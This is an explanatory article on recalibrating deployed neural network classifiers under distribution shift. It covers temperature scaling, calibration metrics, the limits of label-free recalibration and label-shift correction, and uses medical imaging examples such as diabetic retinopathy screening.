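# Recalibrating deployed neural network classifiers under distribution shift from their logits

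## Logits, confidence, calibration and distribution shift

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or medical scan, to one of a fixed list of classes. It also gives a probability that its prediction is right, called its confidence, which people use to decide which predictions to accept and which to check. Recalibration adjusts these probabilities, without retraining the network, to match how often the classifier is right. The usual methods learn the adjustment from labelled examples. They work well when new data resemble those examples, but often work badly when the data come from a different source.

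A recent example comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) froze three pretrained image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) and trained a small classifier on top of each with 3,662 retinal photographs from an eye hospital in India. The classifiers had to decide whether a photograph showed disease serious enough for referral to a specialist. They were then applied unchanged to 1,744 photographs from a hospital in Brest, France. After a standard correction, confidence and accuracy differed by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on average on the Indian images. With the same correction, the gap on the French images was 8.6 to 14.9 points.

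Poyrazer and colleagues worked with archived images, but a hospital that installed such a classifier would face the same gap with fewer ways to detect it. The network would be frozen, because the developer trained it elsewhere and may not allow changes. Staff could log its raw scores for every patient, but they would have few or no correct diagnoses to compare them with, because few clinics can convene a panel of three experts for routine images, as was done to grade the French photographs. The staff could try label-free recalibration, which uses inputs or raw scores from the new population but no labels from it, or they could label a small sample and use that. The population on which the developers built the classifier, here represented by the Indian data, is called the source, and the population it is used on, here represented by the French data, is called the target.

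### From logits to confidence

For each input, the last layer of the network produces one real number per class. These numbers are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

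If a classifier gives three classes the logits (2, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Dividing every logit by 2 before applying softmax gives logits of (1, 0.5, 0) and probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes is the same, but the confidence drops by 16 percentage points. The divisor is called the temperature, a term borrowed from statistical physics.

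Adding a constant to every logit, by contrast, does not change the probabilities. Logits of (12, 11, 10) give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as (2, 1, 0), because every exponential grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, which cancels. Softmax therefore keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. Two photographs can have identical probabilities but very different logits. Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs use this difference, which is lost unless the logits themselves are recorded.

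Temperature scaling can be done without the lost constant. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that dividing the log probabilities by the temperature gives exactly the same probabilities as dividing the logits. In the example, the log probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, each 1 lower than the last, just as the logits are. A hospital that had stored only probabilities could still apply a temperature if it had kept enough decimal places, but it could not recover the logits' overall level.

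### Calibration in a population

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For confidence this means that, among all predictions made with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are right:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability on the left is over a population of inputs and labels, so the condition is defined only for a specified population. As Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, calibration is a property of the classifier and the distribution together, so a classifier can be calibrated for one distribution but not another.

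Distribution shift can make a classifier miscalibrated without any change in the network. Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 0.9 to both sharp and blurred images, but is always right on sharp ones and right 80% of the time on blurred ones. In a clinic where half the images are blurred, 90% of its predictions are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where 80% are blurred, it still assigns confidence 0.9 to both kinds of image, but only 84% of its predictions are right.

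In hospital data, the error changed direction as well as size. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* predicted death within 30 days in four patient cohorts, using one model with one temperature that had been fitted on data from the first cohort. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model underestimated the risk in two cohorts and overestimated it in the other two, so no single adjustment to that group's predictions could have corrected all four.

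### Measuring the gap

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

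$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. If a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and 75 are right, they all fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.15.

Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, which in the two-class case is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

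where $p_i$ is the stated probability of an event and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, looks only at the probability that the classifier gave to the true class $y_i$:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

It punishes confident mistakes severely, since the logarithm falls without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. Assume that the 100 predictions above concern two classes, and compare the original confidence of 0.9 with a corrected confidence of 0.75:

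| Measure | Confidence 0.9, 75 right | Confidence 0.75, 75 right |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.1875 |
| Log loss | 0.655 | 0.562 |

All three improve, but only ECE reaches zero. The Brier score and log loss stay above zero because the classifier cannot separate its 75 correct predictions from its 25 wrong ones. This difference matters because a useless classifier can be perfectly calibrated. In the French retinal data, 73.8% of photographs showed no disease requiring referral. A program that ignored the photograph and always answered "no referral" with confidence 0.738 would have an ECE of zero but find none of the patients who needed referral. The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probabilities gives the best score on average.

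ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries lie. Suppose 50 predictions have confidence 0.91 and all are right, while another 50 have confidence 0.99 and 45 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With twenty equal-width bins, the same predictions fall into two bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.09 in each, and the ECE is 0.09.

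Using more bins does not solve the problem, because small bins are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes every prediction with confidence close to 0.9, and each bin holds a single prediction, then every bin has an accuracy of 0 or 1. The gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.1 nine times out of ten and about 0.9 otherwise, so the ECE averages about 0.18 by chance alone. For the same reason, the measured ECE tends to fall as the sample grows, even when the classifier's calibration stays fixed. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this among several weaknesses of ECE. Bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce the bias, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes several variants of this approach, as well as measures that don't use bins. None of these removes the problem entirely. According to *A Ranking Approach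 for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared form of ECE can be reliable at finite sample sizes without some assumption about the data.

How much this matters in practice varies. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured ECE for the confidence reports of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that it differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten and twenty bins. The reports clustered on a few round values such as 95 and 100, which made the result unusually sensitive to bin edges. A difference of that size could reverse the ranking of two similar calibrators, but it could hardly explain the retinal result, where ECE was at least about four times as large in France as in India.

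The absolute value in the ECE formula also removes the sign of the error. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes models that were overconfident on one set of liver scans and underconfident on another, a reversal that ECE could not show. Choosing a correction requires knowing the direction of the error, which a reliability diagram shows by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin.

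### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

A calibrator is a function that maps logits or probabilities to corrected probabilities. The oldest of those still in wide use is Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, an earlier family of classifiers. For two classes and a single logit $z$, it outputs

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

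The number $a$ stretches or flattens the curve, and $b$ shifts it sideways. Temperature scaling has no $b$, so a predicted probability of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5, as *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) points out. In Platt scaling, $b$ moves the logit at which the probability is 0.5. This can correct a classifier that predicts a disease too often overall, but it can also change which cases count as positive.

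Temperature scaling keeps the stretching but not the shift, and works for any number of classes. It divides all logits by one positive number $T$ and then applies softmax. Every confidence falls if $T$ is above 1 and rises if $T$ is below 1.

Engineers fit both methods in the same way. They set aside labelled source examples that were not used in training, run the frozen network on them once, store the logits, and search for the values of $a$ and $b$, or of $T$, that minimise log loss. For the 100 two-class predictions at confidence 0.9, the gap between the two logits is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Log loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the fitted temperature is exactly 2. The labels are needed to count the 75 correct predictions, and without that count there would be no basis for choosing 2 over any other temperature.

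The search for the best temperature is still easy with real data. Mattei and Loureiro prove that log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum whenever the labelled set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the best temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 1. Those confidences would be correct only if the classifier never erred, and it is more likely that the labelled set was too small to include an error. This could easily happen to an operator with an accurate classifier and thirty labelled patients. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the procedure can never make a classifier more confident.

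Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. Adding it to a deployed classifier therefore does not affect accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all calibrators that apply a linear map to the logits before softmax, temperature scaling is the only one that preserves every prediction. However, a single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction, so it cannot lower confidence on blurred images while raising it on sharp ones, and it cannot correct a bias towards one class.

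Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks of the time gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed that this no longer held for the larger networks of the 2010s. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a much smaller and less accurate design from the 1990s. Temperature scaling reduced the large network's ECE to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a linear map with a weight for every pair of classes, raised it to 25.49%, because it had so many parameters that it overfitted the 5,000 labelled images available.

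Guo and colleagues traced part of the overconfidence to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test images rose. Mattei and Loureiro cite later theoretical results in which calibration does not simply get worse as models grow. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro point out that the statistician David Cox used the two-class version in 1958 to test whether probabilities vary too much or too little. It is still unclear why a single temperature works so well, since the ideal calibrator is usually nonlinear even in simple cases.

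Guo and colleagues explicitly assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. For a classifier in use, this assumption matters more than any of the points above. When it fails, a calibrator fitted on source data can leave large errors, as it did with the French retinal photographs. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) developed a classifier on skin-lesion images mainly from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments skin specialists use, and tested it on smartphone photographs. They calibrated it on source data alone, and its calibration was worse on the smartphone photographs. Its ranking of cases held up comparatively well, so a test of ranking alone would have given little warning that its probabilities had become less reliable.

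### How a target population can differ

In a population, $P(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, $P(y)$ is the class frequencies, $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs within each class, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given an input. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these change between source and target, and each correction method assumes that some property of the data stays fixed.

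Under label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier when a pandemic makes viral pneumonia more common. Sick lungs still look the same, as do healthy ones, but more lungs are sick. An ambiguous X-ray is now more likely to show pneumonia, so a predicted probability of pneumonia that was right before the pandemic is now too low.

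Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ with $P(y \mid x)$ fixed. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, patients at Emory University were younger on average than those at Duke University, where the model originated. This would be pure covariate shift if a mass of a given appearance, in a patient of a given age, were equally likely to be malignant at both hospitals. A classifier that gave the true $P(y \mid x)$ for every input would remain calibrated under such a shift. Real networks are at best calibrated on average over inputs with the same confidence, and a new mix of inputs changes that average, as it did with the blurred images.

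Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, whether or not the inputs also change. The International IgA Nephropathy Prediction Tool, a statistical model rather than a neural network, estimates the risk that a particular kidney disease will progress. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* tested it on patients who received newer drugs and found that it overestimated five-year risk in the intermediate- and higher-risk groups. Because treatment had improved, patients with the same measurements now tended to do better. Label shift also alters $P(y \mid x)$, but the change in class frequencies fully determines how. Concept shift in general follows no such rule, and treatment can change while the inputs look exactly as before.

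Real populations seldom differ in only one of these ways. Referable disease was present in 40.6% of the Indian retinal photographs and 26.2% of the French ones, which looks like label shift. But the mix of cases within the referable class also differed. Proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced grade, made up 20% of referable cases in the Indian data and 8% in the French. The cameras were different too, so the same retina could produce a different image. Correcting only for class frequencies in the French data, from Brest, would have assumed that the distribution of images within each class was the same in both populations, which the data contradict.

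## What unlabelled logits can and cannot reveal

Suppose two clinics install the same frozen classifier, which chooses between two diagnoses. Each logs 1,000 predictions. The two logs contain identical logits, and every prediction has a confidence of 0.9. If 900 of the predictions are right at the first clinic, the classifier is calibrated there and needs no correction, but if only 500 are right at the second, its confidence there should be 0.5.

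A calibrator that works from the logs alone receives the same input at both clinics, so it returns the same output. If it leaves the confidence at 0.9, it is off by 0.4 at the clinic with 500 correct predictions. If it returns 0.7, it is off by 0.2 at both, and no other value has a smaller worst-case error. Longer logs or more varied logits would not help as long as the two logs still matched, because average confidence equals accuracy in a calibrated population, and one set of corrected confidences cannot average both 0.9 and 0.5.

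Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give a short proof along these lines. The classifier's accuracy is 1/4 on one of their target populations and 3/4 on the other, so any label-free procedure has a calibration error of at least 1/4 on one of them. The proof also covers procedures that see the complete inputs, so a clinic that stored every photograph would face the same limit. The new drugs for IgA nephropathy could produce such a pair of populations.

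### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general form of the limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume unlimited data, so that the source distribution $P_S(x, y)$ and the target input distribution $P_T(x)$ are known exactly. These distributions determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if, combined with the assumptions about the shift, they allow only one $P_T(y \mid x)$.

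One half of the proof is immediate, because anyone who knows the label probabilities for every target input can compute the accuracy. For the other half, suppose two versions of $P_T(y \mid x)$ both fit the data. We can then build a two-class classifier that, wherever the versions disagree, predicts the class that is less likely under version one than under version two. Its accuracy is lower under version one, and since both versions fit the data, the data cannot determine which accuracy is correct. This classifier is constructed for the proof, and a particular network might be equally accurate under both versions, but its operator would have no way of knowing that.

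Assumptions about the shift can remove the ambiguity, but different assumptions give different answers. Suppose half the patients in a source population are sick. A dark spot appears on the scans of 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, and a classifier predicts disease whenever there is a spot. In the target population, 78% of scans show a spot, up from 60%. Under covariate shift, the probability of disease given a spot is unchanged, so 75% of patients with a spot are sick. Under label shift, spots are as common as before among sick patients and among healthy ones, so the increase comes from a larger share of sick patients. That share must be 80%, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and 92% of patients with a spot are then sick.

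| In the target population | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, among patients with a spot | 75% | 92% |
| Healthy, among patients without a spot | 88% | 64% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 78% | 86% |

The unlabelled data are the same in both columns. An operator who picked the wrong column would misstate the probability of disease by 17 percentage points for patients with a spot and by 24 for those without.

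Garg and colleagues give a version of this example with continuous inputs and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This claim is too strong, because their derivation contains a sign error, and a classifier that treats the two classes symmetrically can have the same error rate under both assumptions. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the rates differ for some classifiers.

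### Average thresholded confidence

Most shifts are less hostile than the one between the two clinics, and confidence often falls when accuracy does. Garg and colleagues exploit this in average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates target accuracy without target labels:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source examples that it was not trained on. Record its accuracy and a score for each example. The score is either the confidence or the negative entropy, which is high when a few classes hold most of the probability.
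2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source examples scoring above it equals the source accuracy.
3. Apply the same threshold to the unlabelled target examples. The share above it is the estimated target accuracy.

Suppose ten source examples have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and the classifier is right on eight of them. ATC needs a threshold that leaves eight confidences above it, such as 0.65. Ten target examples have confidences of 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. Six of these exceed 0.65, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Averaging the target confidences would give 72%.

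ATC uses only the number of correct source predictions, so it does not matter which eight were right. Some correct predictions may fall below the threshold and some wrong ones above it, but these errors cancel on the source data. The target estimate is accurate if they also cancel on the target data, which nobody can check without target labels. ATC would return the same estimate for both clinics.

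Garg and colleagues tested ATC on variants of ImageNet, a benchmark collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On variants whose images were collected or drawn differently, ATC with negative entropy estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the best earlier method. Across their tests, they report errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods.

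The errors were much larger when the target contained unfamiliar kinds of object within familiar classes. On photographs of 17 classes of animals, ATC's average error was 4.2 points when the target showed the same kinds of animal as the training data, and 11.4 points when it showed new kinds. ATC still did better on the new kinds than the best earlier method, whose error was 23.5 points, but an error of 11 points is too large for setting a temperature with any precision.

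Garg and colleagues also describe a mathematical model with two features in which ATC can fail. One feature separates the classes perfectly, while the other only tends to accompany one class. ATC estimates accuracy exactly however much the strength of that tendency changes, but it overestimates accuracy if the range of the first feature narrows in the target population.

Threshold methods remain in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models but still fits its threshold on source data. The accuracy of these methods can depend heavily on the choice of score. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), ATC's average error on artificially shifted heart images from the two rarest classes was 3.2 points when the score was confidence and 18.8 points when it was energy, which depends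 on the overall level of the logits. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced the error with energy to 4.5 points.

### Calibration, class frequencies and accuracy

An accuracy estimate is one number for a whole population, whereas a calibrator must give a probability for every logit. Moreo nevertheless proves that, for two classes, a perfect solution to either problem would solve the other. The same holds for a third problem, estimating how common each class is in an unlabelled sample. The proofs use oracles, which are imaginary procedures that return the exact answer for any classifier and any unlabelled sample, whether or not anyone could build them.

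Accuracy can be calculated from calibrated probabilities. Suppose the network predicts disease for 400 of 1,000 unlabelled patients and no disease for the other 600, and the calibration oracle is applied to each group separately. If the calibrated probability of disease averages 0.85 in the first group, 340 of those predictions are right. If it averages 0.10 in the second group, 60 of those patients are sick and the other 540 predictions are right. The accuracy is therefore 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. In total, 340 + 60 = 400 patients are sick, which gives the class frequencies.

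Conversely, we can build a perfect calibrator from an accuracy oracle by grouping patients with the same network score and querying the oracle for the network's accuracy on each group. Suppose 200 patients have a score of 0.9 for disease, so the network predicts disease for all of them. If the oracle gives an accuracy of 75% for this group, then 150 are sick and the calibrated probability is 0.75. Another 100 patients have a score of 0.2, so the network predicts no disease. If the oracle gives an accuracy of 70% for them, then 30 are sick and the calibrated probability is 0.30.

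The second reduction applies the oracle separately to each group of patients with equal scores, which practical estimators are not designed for. ATC, for example, would put a whole group on the same side of its threshold and estimate the group's accuracy as either 0% or 100%. An accuracy estimator can therefore be good for a population as a whole but useless as a calibrator in Moreo's construction. The equivalence still extends the theorem of Garg and colleagues, that no accuracy oracle can exist without assumptions about the shift, to oracles for calibration and class frequencies.

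### A temperature set from estimated accuracy

A less demanding approach is to choose a single temperature that makes the average confidence equal the estimated accuracy. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) studies this approach for graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as products bought together, using the features of each item and its neighbours.

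Bahi analyses a simple two-class network on an artificial graph. The logits of items in one class follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and those of the other class follow one with mean $-m$ and the same variance. Comparing the heights of the two curves at a positive logit $t$ gives the probability that the prediction is right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid t) = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

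The network's confidence is $\sigma(t)$, so it is overconfident when $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident when $\kappa$ is above 1. A temperature of $1/\kappa$ corrects either error exactly. Adding noise to the features of the target items raises $s^2$ but leaves $m$ unchanged, so in this model it always causes overconfidence.

Changes in the links can push the error either way. Let $h$ be the proportion of links that join items of the same class, with $h_s$ its value in the source and $h_t$ its value in the target, and let $\rho$ measure how well the features alone separate the classes. For a network calibrated on the source,

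$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h_s(1 - h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h_t(1 - h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

If $\rho$ is 1 and the proportion falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then $\kappa$ is about 0.28 and the correct temperature is about 3.6. A prediction with logit 2 has a confidence of 0.88 but is correct only 64% of the time. In Bahi's simulations, the temperatures from this formula had a 0.99 correlation with the best temperatures fitted on target labels.

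The proportion $h_t$ depends on labels that the operator does not have, so Bahi's method, STAC, starts from an accuracy estimate instead. It computes one estimate with ATC and another from how often the predictions agree after small changes to the features and links. It takes the lower of the two and finds the temperature at which the average confidence matches it. In one simulation, STAC reduced the ECE from 0.203 to 0.100, while a temperature fitted on target labels reached 0.024.

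On five real graphs with added feature noise, the method failed:

| Graph | No correction | Temperature from source labels | STAC | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

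STAC gave a higher ECE than no correction on every graph. The last column shows that a single temperature would have been enough, so the problem was the accuracy estimate. For amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true accuracy was 0.38. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Setting the average confidence to 0.81 therefore guaranteed a calibration error of at least 0.43, almost exactly what Bahi measured.

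### How many target labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on what the operator wants to guarantee. Prediction sets, which are lists of classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, are a demanding case. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proves that a label-free method that guarantees a 90% rate under every possible shift must, in the worst case, list at least 90% of all classes on average, or at least 54 classes out of 60.

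Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out how many target labels would make such sets useful. They place no restriction on the shift and require the chosen rate to hold within every class. A method includes a class in the set if its score passes a threshold for that class, and each threshold must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. For $K$ classes, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

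$$\frac{K \log K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of labels required. The factor $K$ arises because each class has its own threshold, and the factor $\log K$ arises because all the thresholds must be right at once. The lower bound applies when the operator fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

This takes many labels even before precision becomes an issue. With 60 classes, a 90% rate and 95% certainty that the guarantee holds for all of them, Han and colleagues' procedure needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before it can exclude anything from every class's predictions. With 79 labels per class, its sets were still 4.4 times as large as those of a standard method that used the same labels but gave no such joint guarantee. Rare classes increase the number of labels needed if the operator labels cases as they arrive. In a simulation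 with 345 classes, some ten times as common as others, 31,395 labels still left 59% of the classes without a usable threshold.

Estimating a single confidence value takes far fewer labels. Among 16 labelled cases, about 14 predictions would be correct at the clinic with 90% accuracy and about 8 at the clinic with 50%. A rule that chose 90% when at least 12 were correct, and 50% otherwise, would be wrong less than 4% of the time at either clinic. Finer distinctions again need many more labels. When the true accuracy is 90%, estimating it with a standard error of two percentage points takes 225 labels, and one point takes 900.

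A calibrator that can fit any rising curve needs more labels than one that only shifts a known curve. In *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, Li and Yang (2026) measure how much each increases the Brier score over the ideal calibrator. With 16 labels and constant factors ignored, the increase is about 0.16 for an unknown rising curve and at most about 0.06 for a shift. If 300 sites with similar curves pooled 16 labels each, the increase from learning the shared curve would fall to about 0.0035. Each site would then need its own labels mainly to estimate its shift. These figures show how the increase scales and do not predict the error in any one deployment.

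Afrin and Shihab tested such small samples on language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. The judges stated their confidence as a number in text, so the results are indirect evidence about logits. Across 448 transfers between tasks, a temperature fitted on 16 target labels reduced the average ECE from 0.39 to 0.25 but worsened the Brier score in 9% of transfers. A temperature fitted only on the source task reduced the average ECE to 0.28, so most of the improvement required no target labels, but it worsened the Brier score in 13% of transfers. Source-fitted Platt scaling worsened it in 34%. Proving that a calibrator had failed was much harder than fitting a new one. In simulations, their statistical test detected only 13% of failures even with 1,024 labels.

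All of these counts assume that the labels are correct. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that labels from one annotator with unknown error rates can leave the calibration error undetermined. In one example, the same data were consistent with calibration errors of both 0.125 and 0.156. A clinic with a single grader may therefore need a second opinion on some of its cases before it collects more.

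### What each kind of shift lets an operator assume

Without target labels, the operator must assume something about the shift. Under covariate shift, the source labels are still a valid guide for target inputs that resemble source inputs. Under label shift, the operator only has to estimate the class frequencies. Under concept shift, the operator has no comparable help without knowing how the labels have changed, for example from a trial of a new drug. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) instead relies on a second model that is already roughly calibrated on the target. It suggests using a small labelled sample to choose that model when the operator has no other reason to trust it.

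Logs can show that something has changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes a test that compares a classifier's predictions on source and target data. Given enough scans, it would detect the rise from 60% to 78% in the spots example, but both assumptions explain that rise equally well. Although the test is meant for label shift, it sometimes also responds to covariate and concept shift, so an alarm does not identify the cause.

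An operator can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the distribution of target logits must be a mixture of the source distributions for each class. In the same example, the share of scans with a spot would have to lie between 30% and 90%, so a share of 95% would refute the assumption, but a share of 78% does not confirm it. For covariate shift, the operator can check whether target inputs fall outside the range of the source data, but not whether $P(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same within that range. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that neither assumption can be verified without target labels. Concept shift may leave no trace in the logs, as at the two clinics.

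Written records can sometimes supply information missing from the logs. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the target's labelling scheme had no category for one cancer subtype. The paper's procedures for estimating class frequencies and detecting such mismatches did not reveal this, so the correction had to come from the patient cohort's documentation.

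## Correcting for changed class frequencies

Under label shift, the source and target populations differ only in how common each class is. Operators who know the class frequencies in both populations can correct every probability with a formula. If they know only the source frequencies, they can often estimate the target frequencies from logged outputs.

For example, a classifier might predict a disease that half of the source patients have. It outputs a disease probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. The output is 0.8 for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The classifier is calibrated on the source, because 80% of the source patients with an output of 0.8 are sick.

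Now a clinic installs the classifier, and only 10% of its patients are sick. Among 1,000 patients there, 80 of the 100 sick ones and 180 of the 900 healthy ones get an output of 0.8. Only 80 of the 260 patients with that output, or 31%, are sick.

### The log-ratio correction

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given input $x$ is $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)/P(x)$ in either population. Label shift leaves $P(x \mid y)$ unchanged, so it cancels when we divide the target version by the source version:

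$$\frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_S(y \mid x)} = \frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)} \cdot \frac{P_S(x)}{P_T(x)}$$

The last fraction is the same for every class, so it disappears once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. To correct the source probabilities, we therefore multiply each one by its class's frequency ratio $r_k = P_T(k)/P_S(k)$ and rescale. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so multiplying a probability by $r_k$ is the same as adding $\log r_k$ to its logit:

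$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k + \log r_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + \log r_j}}$$

The derivation also works with the classifier's output in place of $x$, because the outputs within each class have the same distribution in both populations. The source probabilities therefore only need to be calibrated, not exactly right for each patient.

In the example, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for health. An output of 0.8 becomes

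$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.52} \approx 0.31$$

which matches the 80 sick patients among 260. An output of 0.2 becomes 0.027, which matches the 20 sick patients among the other 740.

ECE would not have revealed this error. Before the correction, every prediction, whether of disease or health, had a confidence of 0.8, and 800 of the 1,000 were right. Confidence equalled accuracy, so ECE was zero, even though the stated probability of disease was 49 percentage points too high for 260 patients. The error appears only if calibration is measured separately for each class.

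Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can change predictions. Both corrected outputs are below 0.5, so the classifier now predicts that every patient is healthy. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but it no longer detects any sick patients. The corrected probabilities are still useful if the clinic chooses its threshold based on how bad each error is. If missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as referring a healthy one, the clinic should refer everyone whose probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, which includes all 260 patients at 31%.

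### Estimating the new frequency

The simplest estimate of the target frequency is the average output. Here it is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 35.6%, although only 10% of patients are sick. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) proves that this average always understates the change for a two-class classifier that is calibrated on the source. If a class has become rarer, the average lies above its true target frequency and no higher than its source frequency. If it has become more common, the average lies below its true target frequency and no lower than its source frequency. There are counterexamples with three classes.

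Their proof also shows how much of a change in class frequency appears in the average output. In the example, the average output is 0.68 for sick patients and 0.32 for healthy ones, and the difference, 0.36, is the share of the change that appears. The frequency of sick patients fell by 40 points, so the average output fell by 0.36 × 40 = 14.4 points, from 50% to 35.6%. It would have fallen by the full 40 points only if the classifier separated the classes perfectly.

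Black-box shift estimation uses the classifier's known error rates instead. Let $C$ be its confusion matrix on labelled source data, where each entry is the share of all examples with a given predicted class and a given true class. Let $\mu$ list how often the classifier predicts each class on the target. Under label shift, $Cr = \mu$, so inverting the matrix gives the frequency ratios. In the example,

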